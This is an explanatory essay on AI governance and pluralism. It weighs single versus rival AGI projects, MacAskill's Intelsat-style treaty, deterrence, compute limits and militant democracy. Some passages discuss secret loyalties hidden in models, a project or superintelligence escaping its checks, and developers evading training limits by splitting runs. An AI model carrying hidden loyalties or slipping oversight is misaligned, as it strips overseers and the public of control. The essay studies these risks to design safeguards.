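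Open weights make this approach much harder, because a developer can't sort users after publishing a model. As *AI Goes Off the Grid* puts it, technical safeguards fail "when users control the code". The developer has to limit what the model can do before releasing it, for example by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. This works only if the developer knows what the model is learning. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended.

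Publishing weaker models and restricting only the most dangerous ones would preserve most of the benefits of wide access. For example, a Catholic hospice needs a model that can discuss death, but would lose very little if that model couldn't hack into a bank's computers.

### Monitoring that reveals only what it must

Some monitoring may still be necessary, but it doesn't have to show officials everything. For example, software called SecureDNA uses encryption to compare DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences, without revealing the orders to the people who run the system. Dangerous orders get flagged, while most customers' research stays private. A data centre could also report that a customer had exceeded a limit on computing power without reporting what the customer was training.

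Monitoring works best where a dangerous activity depends on a few facilities, such as DNA manufacturers or large data centres. It works much less well for models run on personal computers, because it would require software on every capable machine. Even if that software kept nearly all the data it examined private, people would have to trust whoever could update it.

The list of forbidden things also needs to be protected from secret changes. An official who could secretly add the phrase "general strike" to a list of pathogens would have a political surveillance system. Inspectors from rival parties and countries could check the list in private, and a change could require approval from several of them. Publishing the list would also prevent secret additions, but it would tell attackers which sequences to look for.

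### Local freedom inside enforceable limits

In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, the essayist Chalmers argues against replacing AI companies with a federation of communities that own small models. It is often unclear who belongs to a community, and its meetings may attract mostly activists and professionals. Small models also need expensive computers, common technical standards and someone to settle disputes. Chalmers thinks communities can't provide all this by voluntary agreement. Following Alexis de Tocqueville, he adds that a self-governing community can still be unfree, because neighbours pressure one another to conform.

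Chalmers's alternative draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations divide up the water in each canal and watch their own members. Disputes between associations go to a water court in Valencia that has met weekly for at least five centuries. Chalmers would have doctors govern medical AI and other groups govern AI in their own fields, while states handle matters such as the theft of model weights and limits on dangerous capabilities. Insurers and professional bodies could refuse to accept a model they considered unsafe, so an AI company would have to satisfy many institutions.

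This arrangement suits pluralism because a limit on pathogen design leaves most other questions to local groups. A Catholic medical association and a secular one could set different rules for AI that advises dying patients. But the professions may use safety as an excuse to protect their jobs, and Chalmers admits that his proposal doesn't change who produces frontier AI.

The comparison with irrigation is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A farmer who takes too much water harms neighbours who can see the empty canal and will meet him again. Someone who releases a pathogen may harm strangers on another continent, and nobody can undo the release. The upper level would therefore have to prevent some acts, which requires more power than settling disputes afterwards.

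An agency that tests the most dangerous AI models could still have responsibilities as narrow as the water court's, which has no say over where farmers worship. But unlike the court's judges, who gain no weapons from their work, the agency would have access to those models, so people outside it would need to be able to stop it from using them.

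## One jointly governed AI project or several rivals

An agency that only tests dangerous models would leave several companies racing to build them. Governments could end that race by moving the most advanced AI into one project, but whoever ran it would have a monopoly. Most proposals for such a project aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI). The philosopher William MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

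### What one Western project would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to rush safety testing. But governments could also slow the race through regulation, and competition sometimes makes AI safer. For example, companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

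The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. Suppose the lead grew from six months to nine. If China responded by merging its own projects and gained four months, the lead would shrink to five. A government that had merged its AI companies to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead it was.

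A single project would have fewer systems to defend against thieves and would probably get more help from the security services, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson expect that most thieves would find its models harder to steal, but they are less sure about China, which has the resources and would have a stronger motive. They see no reason in principle why the American government couldn't secure several projects.

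They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct, so a secret loyalty would be easier to hide. It also wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have only much weaker AI. And it would probably work more closely with the White House, because a president can follow one project more easily than five.

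Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably bad, mainly because of this concentration of power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They hadn't seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become extremely powerful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests checks including specialised internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. These could catch honest mistakes, but auditors who work for the project would be a weak check on a determined leader.

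Whether one project is better than several depends partly on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who put it at 50%, and thought a single project would halve it, might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single AI project is not inevitable, though some people favour planning one now because they think it is. Training costs may become enormous, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. To stop one developer from getting too far ahead, a government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. ("Effective" computing power counts better training methods as well as more chips.) Unlike a fixed delay, the rivals'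 lag would shrink as progress sped up. They would be about a year behind if effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, but only a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month.

### How the first project could become a world government

MacAskill's case for a joint project rests partly on an argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026):

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide what rules its AI will follow, and its governing board would probably have the final say.
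2. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive advantage. It might build an army, disarm other countries and stop them from developing superintelligence of their own.
3. Nobody could then overrule the board. It might hand power back to other governments, but only if it wanted to.

The second step is the most doubtful, because it requires very fast progress that lasts a long time and needs little help from outside the project. If any of these conditions failed, competitors could catch up and existing governments would carry on. Forethought says only that nobody can rule the scenario out.

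A private company's AI project is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government could seize it first. A state's project would have no government above it, though foreign countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to threaten because it would have more armies and might include every country that makes the equipment. Adding members reduces each member's power over the project, but it also leaves fewer outsiders who could resist it.

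If an AI project might end up governing the world, its founders should design it to do so. Forethought favours putting governments in charge rather than companies, because corporate boards are untested at controlling political power. It also favours several governments over one, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The arrangement should be temporary, because people could design a better one later with AI's help.

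Countries in a jointly governed project would have fixed, unequal shares of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Countries outside the project would need a share of the benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might try to steal its models or bomb its data centres.

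More controversially, Forethought would have a coalition of democracies, rather than all countries, govern the project. It doubts that the United States would accept a global democracy. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the surveyed countries most likely to join the project.

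### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat shows several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology, and that both the United States and its allies gained more than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

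The founders of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill thinks leaving it out at first would make China more likely to take part.

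Other countries and large companies could buy shares, but only countries would vote. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would aim to get far enough ahead that it could slow down without being overtaken.

Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models without permission would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

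The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would influence only a few important decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as a strength because it makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. The allies would still have some bargaining power. For example, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips.

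### Counting the votes

Votes would be proportional to shares owned. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would get 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone and would have all the voting power on them, as measured by the Banzhaf index.

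Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include the choice of company, limits on the rules the AI follows, the deployment of models, the release of weights, and changes to the treaty. Whether the United States could make these decisions alone depends on how many of the other shares carry votes.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
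|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52/100 = 52% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| Only the founders' | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

The 23% would carry no votes if nobody had bought it or if companies had bought all of it. The United States would then pass the two-thirds test on its own. This could easily happen in the early years, since MacAskill wants to sell these shares in stages.

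Other countries wouldn't have to buy much to prevent this. If they held x points of the 23, the United States would have 52/(77 + x) of the votes, which falls below two-thirds once x is greater than 1. But the draft treaty is unclear on whether countries in good standing can vote if they aren't members. If they can't, the United States would have 52/(67 + x) of the votes, and other countries would need more than 11 of the 23 points.

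The United States might also be able to keep other countries from buying in. Excluding a willing country from membership counts as a major decision, so if the American government started with two-thirds of the votes, it could turn away buyers who would reduce its share. It could also rewrite the treaty.

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a separate safeguard against this: two-thirds of the founders must also agree to any major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a decision. If the eight held equal shares, four of them would have a veto with only 7.5% of the equity. However, the voting clause of his draft treaty, which appears in full in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. In the cases where the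 United States has two-thirds by itself, it could then make major decisions alone, and the project would be an American one with foreign investors rather than a joint one.

The drafters could add the sentence or require two-thirds of all shares, including unsold ones and those held by companies. The United States would then always need 14.7 more points. The other founders have 15 points in total, so they could supply these only if nearly all of them agreed.

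### Locks, switches and time limits

The founders would also need a way to stop the United States if it ignored the votes. MacAskill suggests encrypting the model weights and using a method called Shamir's secret sharing to split the key among the founders, so that unlocking the weights takes two-thirds of them. If any two of three founders should be able to unlock a model, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each founder gets one point on the line. Two founders can combine their points to work out the line and the key, but one founder alone learns nothing about the key because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. For six founders out of nine, the line becomes a curve of degree five, which takes six points to determine.

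A data centre has to unlock a model to run it, though, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. An American president could send troops to seize a model while it was running. MacAskill therefore wants the leaders of every founding member to have access to switches that shut the data centres down.

If any founding country could use a shutdown switch alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of a hack or a reckless leader, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown each year would be about 17%. Requiring six founders to act together would lower that risk, but the United States could then block a shutdown with only three allies. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches at all. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, but this would protect the other founders less because the United States would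 keep its own chips.

The treaty would be temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. The United States began with about 61% of the votes in 1964 and accepted a limit of 40% in the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. But satellites never gave the United States the ability to overpower the other members. With superintelligence, the country in charge could make renegotiation pointless within five years.

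MacAskill also wants the AI itself to be loyal to no single country or person. This could help even if the locks and switches failed, since a president who seized the data centres would have a model that refused to serve him alone. He would need time to retrain it, and the other founders could use that time to respond. But auditors would have to rule out secret loyalties, and the treaty would have to list retraining as a major decision. It currently does so only when retraining changes the limits on the model's rules.

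MacAskill has grown more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that any acceleration in AI progress from software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI do what people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. He still tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, though he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. He agrees with Hadshar and Davidson that a joint project would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would, and values it mainly as an improvement on a project that the United States runs alone.

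### What the plan does to pluralism

The founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. None is in Africa or Latin America, and none has a Muslim or Hindu majority. Forethought argues that this matters less than avoiding one-man rule, because going from representing one person to representing 100 million is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of humanity adds only about one more. But the number of people a coalition represents is a poor measure of how many ways of life it represents. It could represent several hundred million people and still include nobody who sees questions about God or the family as most Nigerians or Indonesians do.

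Other countries would have little say even if their shares carried votes. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing would be split equally and half by population, so India, the world's most populous country, would get only about 1% of the equity. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board.

The rule against authoritarian governments controlling the project is mostly about power, since it concerns whether citizens can remove their rulers. It doesn't require members to share a religion or an economic system. China could even buy shares and vote. But the power to exclude willing buyers has no stated criteria, so members could use it against a democracy whose politics they disliked.

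A single set of rules for the AI is a greater danger to pluralism. If the board banned only loyalty to one country and help with weapons of mass destruction, communities could still adapt the project's models to their own outlook. If it also decided how models should discuss blasphemy or assisted dying, one vote would decide this for everyone who used frontier AI. Treating limits on the AI's rules as a major decision makes them harder to impose but also harder to remove.

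The effect of restricting rival projects depends on what is restricted. MacAskill's summary proposes banning all frontier training outside the project. His draft treaty is milder and would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 calculations if the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model could not do much to automate AI research. This would leave room for a large model built around one country's law or one religion's texts. Another proposal in the same Forethought series would restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage others, such as forecasting and ethical reasoning, though its author isn't sure that developers can separate the two.

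### Deterrence between rival states

States that don't trust one another enough for a joint project could instead threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that a state would act to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. It could spy on the rival's project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If each state expects its rivals to respond this way, none has much to gain from rushing for dominance. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

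Deterrence does not require agreement about values, so it would let very different political systems survive side by side. It is a cruder form of mutual restraint than Deudney's negarchy because no institution has authority over the states. But like a treaty between governments, it would not protect people whose own government used AI to silence them.

It also requires each side to know when the other has gone too far. A nuclear strike is obvious, but a breakthrough in training methods might look like routine work at the data centre. Suppose 1 in 100 large training runs is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency recognises 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. About 85% of the attacks based on those alarms would hit harmless projects, and any of them could start a war. A state might also hide its work, or progress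 too quickly for a rival to react.

### Verified limits and common rules

Inspections could reduce false alarms and secret projects. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because large training runs need huge numbers of chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second. It would need about 290 days to reach the limit of 10^27 calculations in MacAskill's treaty. If inspectors could confirm the number of chips and that the chips had spent only 30 days on training, they would know, without seeing the training data, that the run used about a tenth of the limit.

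Such a limit would have to fall as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability dropped by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^27 calculations to train today would take about 10^26 two years from now. The limit would eventually cover universities and small companies, and inspectors would have far more places to visit. Developers could also evade it by splitting a training run among many hidden sites.

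Training could be limited without a joint project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several rival projects could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Alternatively, one project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them.

| Arrangement | Who builds frontier AI | Effect on pluralism | Main danger |
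|---|---|---|---|
| One Western project | One government or its contractor | One outlook, unless others may adapt the models | The head of government controls it |
| Intelsat for AGI | A coalition | The same, with several governments choosing the limits | The United States or a united coalition escapes control |
| Deterrence | Rival states | Protects differences between states, not within them | War after a false alarm |
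| Verified limits | Anyone who stays within them | Little effect on outlook, but fewer large models | Hidden training and better methods |
| Rivals under common rules | Several approved projects | Several outlooks can compete | The approving body has favourites |

Rival projects under common rules seem best for pluralism. People who disliked one project's models could use another's, and the projects could help expose one another's misconduct. The approving body would be powerful, but it would have no frontier models of its own, and published technical criteria would make it harder for the body to reject a developer for its opinions. But this arrangement depends on regulators keeping up. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, a rival a month behind might be unable to check the leader, and the case for a joint project would be much stronger.

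### Where talks stand in late 2026

No government has proposed anything like MacAskill's treaty, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports.

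Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). An incident channel would make deterrence safer because a government that saw something alarming could ask about it before attacking, but it wouldn't limit what either country may build.

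In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Without the United States and China, such a body would have little authority over the leading developers.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. That makes a joint project or binding limits on training unlikely for now.

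The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think new American restrictions on AI chips will strain it. Those restrictions may help the United States keep its lead, but they give China a reason to distrust any limit on training that would preserve that lead.

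## The common rules that pluralism itself requires

A balance of power between the United States and China would not protect dissidents in either country. Similarly, if a country consisted of a thousand self-governing towns, each with its own creed and AI, every town could still silence its own dissenters even though none could rule the others. Keeping beliefs diverse therefore requires some rules that apply everywhere.

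### One-party rule in the American South

Madison expected a large country to stop a sect that dominated one state from dominating the rest, but this did not help people who lived in that state. From around 1900 until the 1960s, Democrats ran most southern states with almost no opposition and kept most black citizens from voting. In Mississippi, a white clerk decided whether each applicant could read well enough to register. According to the Constitutional Rights Foundation's *Race and Voting*, clerks gave black applicants complicated technical passages to interpret and gave white applicants simple sentences. Over 90% of Mississippi's black men of voting age were registered during Reconstruction, just after the Civil War, but by March 1965 only 6.7% of the state's black adults were registered.

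Lawsuits over voting discrimination had achieved little because states answered each one by inventing a new obstacle, as Congressional Digest explains. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 instead used a formula to identify places that had a literacy test or similar requirement and where fewer than half of eligible voters had registered or voted in 1964, according to EBSCO's *Voting Rights Act of 1965*. These included six southern states and part of North Carolina. The act stopped these places from using such tests and sent federal examiners to register voters, as The Washington Informer's *By the Numbers* reports. They also needed federal approval to change their voting rules.

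The table's figures for 1965 and 1988 come from the Justice Department's *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws*, and those for 1967 come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states*. The gap is the white registration rate minus the black rate, in percentage points.

| State | Black registration, March 1965 | September 1967 | November 1988 | Gap in 1965 | Gap in 1988 |
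|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% | 68.4% | 49.9 | 6.6 |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 35.2 | 7.1 |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% | 77.1% | 48.9 | −2.0 |
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% | 74.2% | 63.2 | 6.3 |
| North Carolina | 46.8% | 51.3% | 58.2% | 50.0 | 7.4 |

The act was not the only cause. Activists organised more than 200 registration drives between 1966 and 1968, according to *The American Promise*, and black registration also rose in states that the formula left out. By 1967 it had risen by an average of 28 percentage points in the six fully covered southern states and 11 points in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas. Those four had started at about twice the level, so they had less room to improve. But activists had also run drives in Mississippi before 1965, and those failed while clerks could reject every applicant.

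The Voting Rights Act regulated conduct, so segregationists could still publish, vote and stand for office. One of them, George Wallace, carried five southern states in the 1968 presidential election. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Voting Rights Act of 1965* reports that white turnout rose as well. The South had 72 black elected officials when the act passed and 1,588 a decade later, according to *The American Promise*. The federal government had imposed a uniform rule against the wishes of local majorities, and the rule widened the range of people and opinions with a share of power.

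That government had also tolerated the exclusion for about seventy years before it acted, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula. Members of a small group can't count on a central government to protect them just because it can.

### Protecting groups or protecting their members

Some philosophers think the central authority should leave groups alone. Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, argues that freedom of association is the basic principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the title compares society to a sea and associations to islands in it. Each association makes its own rules, which may be thoroughly illiberal, and people who dislike them can leave. Most liberals think the freedom to associate and to leave is necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking it is enough.

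If the state forced a religious group that keeps women at home to let them have careers, other members would have to act against their consciences. According to the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, Kukathas argues that the group isn't forcing women who object to act against their own consciences as long as they are free to leave. This view is attractive because it gives nobody the power to reform everyone else's way of life.

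In *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, Levy thinks that liberals have always been divided about where the danger to liberty lies. Those he calls pluralists fear the state and value churches, towns and clubs as protection against it. Rationalists fear petty tyrants inside such groups and want a state strong enough to restrain them. Each side tends to overlook the danger that the other fears. The historian Lord Acton understood the dangers of centralised nation-states better than most people of his time and knew that slavery was evil, yet he thought the main threat to liberty in the American Civil War was Lincoln's assertion of federal power.

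Levy usually sides with the pluralists but doubts that any formula can combine the strengths of both views, so he would judge case by case. Kukathas, replying to Levy, agrees that the tension is permanent. He points out that some dissenters want to change their group rather than leave it, and look for outside help.

The South is a hard case for anyone who relies on exit. About six million black southerners moved away between 1910 and 1970, and those who stayed still couldn't vote. Kukathas could answer that a state government backed by violence is not a voluntary association. But Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how something similar could happen without any unjust law. White residents form an association whose members refuse to deal with black families and shun any white person who won't join. Everyone is only choosing whom to associate with, but together they create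 a stable order much like apartheid. The right to leave the association doesn't help the black families, because they never belonged to it.

### When the right to leave is empty

People can also be free to leave but lack the means to do so. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba, where members owned everything in common, expelled several men after they joined another church. The men asked for a share of what they had worked for, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were owed nothing. Anyone else in the colony who had doubts could see that acting on them might mean leaving with nothing.

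In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat argue against Kukathas that people need the capability to leave a group, as well as nobody stopping them. In practice, this means things like money, a usable education and some idea of what life is like elsewhere.

People who leave a group also need somewhere to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to leave a group separately from a group's right to exclude people. If every community used its right to exclude, someone who left one might find all the others closed. Levy therefore thinks freedom depends on a space between groups, such as a city or a labour market, where the same rules apply to everyone. He expects the modern state to help keep that space open.

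AI could make leaving a community much harder without changing anyone's legal rights. Suppose the elders of a strict sect run the AI system that handles members' messages, payments and schooling. A woman who wants to leave has to look up rents, save money, ask about jobs and find a lawyer. If this takes 30 separate steps, and gossip has a 2% chance of exposing each one, she has a 55% chance (0.98^30) of completing them all unnoticed. If the AI system has a 20% chance of detecting each step, her chance falls to about 0.1%. Once the elders find out, they can pressure her family before she has told anyone.

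Dependence on a single provider would cause a different problem. If the sect, the city's employers and its landlords all used the same company's AI, the woman would still depend on that company after leaving the sect. It would hold her records and could pass the sect's complaints about her to employers and landlords.

Letting a community such as a sect run its own model can free it from a big company's values, but it can also give the community's leaders control over every member. The community could keep its model if members were able to use another one privately and take their records with them when they left.

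### Parties that would end pluralism

Other groups want to decide how everyone lives, not just their own members. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described a paradox: if a society tolerates the intolerant without limit, they may destroy it and tolerance with it. He thought it would be very unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he wanted to keep the right to use force, because some movements refuse to argue and teach their followers to respond with violence. This is more cautious than the position Fücks describes in *No Freedom for the Enemies of Freedom?*, which takes Popper to have wanted zero tolerance for the intolerant.

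Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, wanted democracies to act earlier. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascists had used free speech and elections as a Trojan horse. He called for "militant democracy", which would restrict rights to save them, even if this violated fundamental principles. He answered the objection that nobody can suppress an idea by saying that fascism was only a technique for gaining power. That answer is too convenient, because it lets a government punish people for their opinions while claiming that they have none.

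*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* surveys a mixture of measures. Many states banned private armies, political uniforms and unlicensed weapons. Others made it a crime to disparage democratic institutions. Finland prohibited party armies in 1933 and uniforms in 1934 but let a fascist party keep taking part in politics. Without its military trappings, the party became insignificant. Czechoslovakia outlawed its German Nazi parties in 1933. Two years later, a new party with much the same supporters won 44 seats in parliament, one fewer than the leading party of government.

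Loewenstein also praised Estonia for preserving democracy by undemocratic methods. Its president had used emergency powers against a fascist movement and then set up one-party rule, which Loewenstein expected to be temporary. Opposition parties were still illegal when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* points out that Loewenstein never worked out a systematic justification for his proposal. Without one, it is hard to say where militant democracy should stop.

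### Germany's test for banning a party

In Germany today, only the two chambers of the federal parliament and the federal government can ask for a political party to be banned, and the Constitutional Court decides. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports that the court has banned two parties in 75 years: a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

In 2017 the court refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* sets out three conditions for a ban:

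1. The party's aims are directed against human dignity, democracy or the rule of law.
2. The party works systematically towards those aims. A ban is not "a prohibition of views or ideology".
3. There are "specific and weighty indications" that the party could at least possibly succeed. Using force counts as one, and so does creating an atmosphere of fear in a particular area.

The NPD met the first two conditions, since it was working towards an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. It failed the third, which *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018) calls the "potentiality" criterion. The party had won 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election, had about 5,000 members and held no seats in the federal or state parliaments. The court had not required potentiality in 1956. If it had, the Communists, who had won only 2.2% in the previous election, might have avoided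 a ban.

*Regulating Parties by Constitutional Rules in Liberal Democracies* treats party regulation as a trade-off between the risk of banning harmless parties and the risk of sparing dangerous ones. A hypothetical example shows how the third condition affects this trade-off. Suppose that ten of 500 radical parties would abolish elections, and that a court correctly identifies eight of them but also misjudges 49 of the 490 harmless parties as dangerous. If it bans all 57 parties it judges dangerous, 49 of the bans are mistakes. Now assume that only a tenth of the parties of each kind could ever win power, and that the court can tell which. If it bans a party only when it judges the party both dangerous and able to win power, it makes about five mistakes instead of 49. The public is just as safe, because the additional dangerous parties it spares could not have won power.

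The proportion of mistaken bans stays the same, however, and each mistake now silences a party with a large following. Germany faces this problem with the Alternative for Germany (AfD), parts of which are far-right. The AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, and in December Ulrich Siegmund became its first state premier. This led several other states to call for a ban to be examined, according to MOZ's *Bundesratsinitiative* (2026). At least 1,051 lawyers had already demanded ban proceedings in August (n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026)). Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the court, thinks a ban would have no chance and that seeking one is politically very unwise (n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026)). In a May poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% opposed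 a ban and 38% supported one.

### Whether bans work

Nobody knows whether party bans generally protect democracy. Schmotz and Gerschewski, in *Is Militant Democracy Effective?*, found "remarkably little systematic evidence" on the question and set out to test it with data on democracies from 1945 to 2024. They contrast West Germany, the usual success story, with Turkey, where bans may have helped to weaken democracy. Turkey's constitutional court banned the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998. Four years later, a new party that included many of its politicians won power under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and Turkey later became much more authoritarian. It is hard to credit West Germany's success to its bans, because the country also had a booming economy and foreign troops on its soil.

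The Nazis were themselves banned for a time. Several German states outlawed the party in 1922, and a national ban followed its failed coup in 1923 (Katholische Akademie in Bayern, *Self-protection mechanisms of the Basic Law*). States enforced the bans unevenly, so a party that was illegal in Prussia could move its activities to Bavaria. A stricter ban might have worked, but this history doesn't show that it would have.

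A ban may also let extremists present themselves as victims. The Centre for European Reform's *Political bans may be legal, but they are unlikely to save democracy* takes this criticism seriously, but adds that people who would rather let extremists fail in office underestimate the damage extremists can do there. In a survey experiment with 605 Germans, Heckhausen found that reading about such measures had no significant effect on support for the AfD. The experiment tested the effect of debates about militant democracy, and an actual ban could provoke a much stronger reaction.

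Politics can influence which organisations get banned, even in a country with strong courts. The Loop's *Why democracies ban extremist organisations* finds that German bans follow public pressure as well as the law. Countries whose courts can be trusted to use bans fairly probably also need them least.

### Turning belief rules into something narrower

The German test starts with a party's beliefs and adds conditions about its conduct and capacity. Legislators can often leave beliefs out of their rules altogether.

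| Belief rule | Conduct rule | Capacity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of an authoritarian party may not run AI companies | Nobody who has plotted a coup may run one | Nobody may control enough AI to carry out a coup |
| Parties that reject democracy are illegal | Parties may not use violence or keep private armies | No governing party can postpone an election or command military AI alone |
| Sects may not teach total obedience | Nobody may threaten a member who wants to leave | No sect may be its members' only source of AI, work and records |

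Enforcing a conduct rule still requires evidence, and the best evidence of a plot is often what people have said. A court can use a speech to prove a plan for violence without making the opinions in it illegal, so someone who shares those opinions but has planned nothing has not broken the rule.

Conduct rules may also come too late. A party could obey every law until it won an election, then use obedient AI to make sure it never lost another. This is the best argument for judging parties by their aims. The argument is weaker if winning an election doesn't bring control of all the state's AI, because voters could then elect a radical government and still remove it. If capacity rules fail, a country may have to either ban a party for what it is likely to do or trust it with power that nobody could take back.

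### Agreeing for different reasons

Common rules last only if enough people are willing to defend them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people with different religions and philosophies can reach an overlapping consensus, in which each supports the same basic rules for their own reasons. For example, a Baptist might support a rule against punishing people for leaving a religion because he believes forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist might support it because she believes people should think for themselves.

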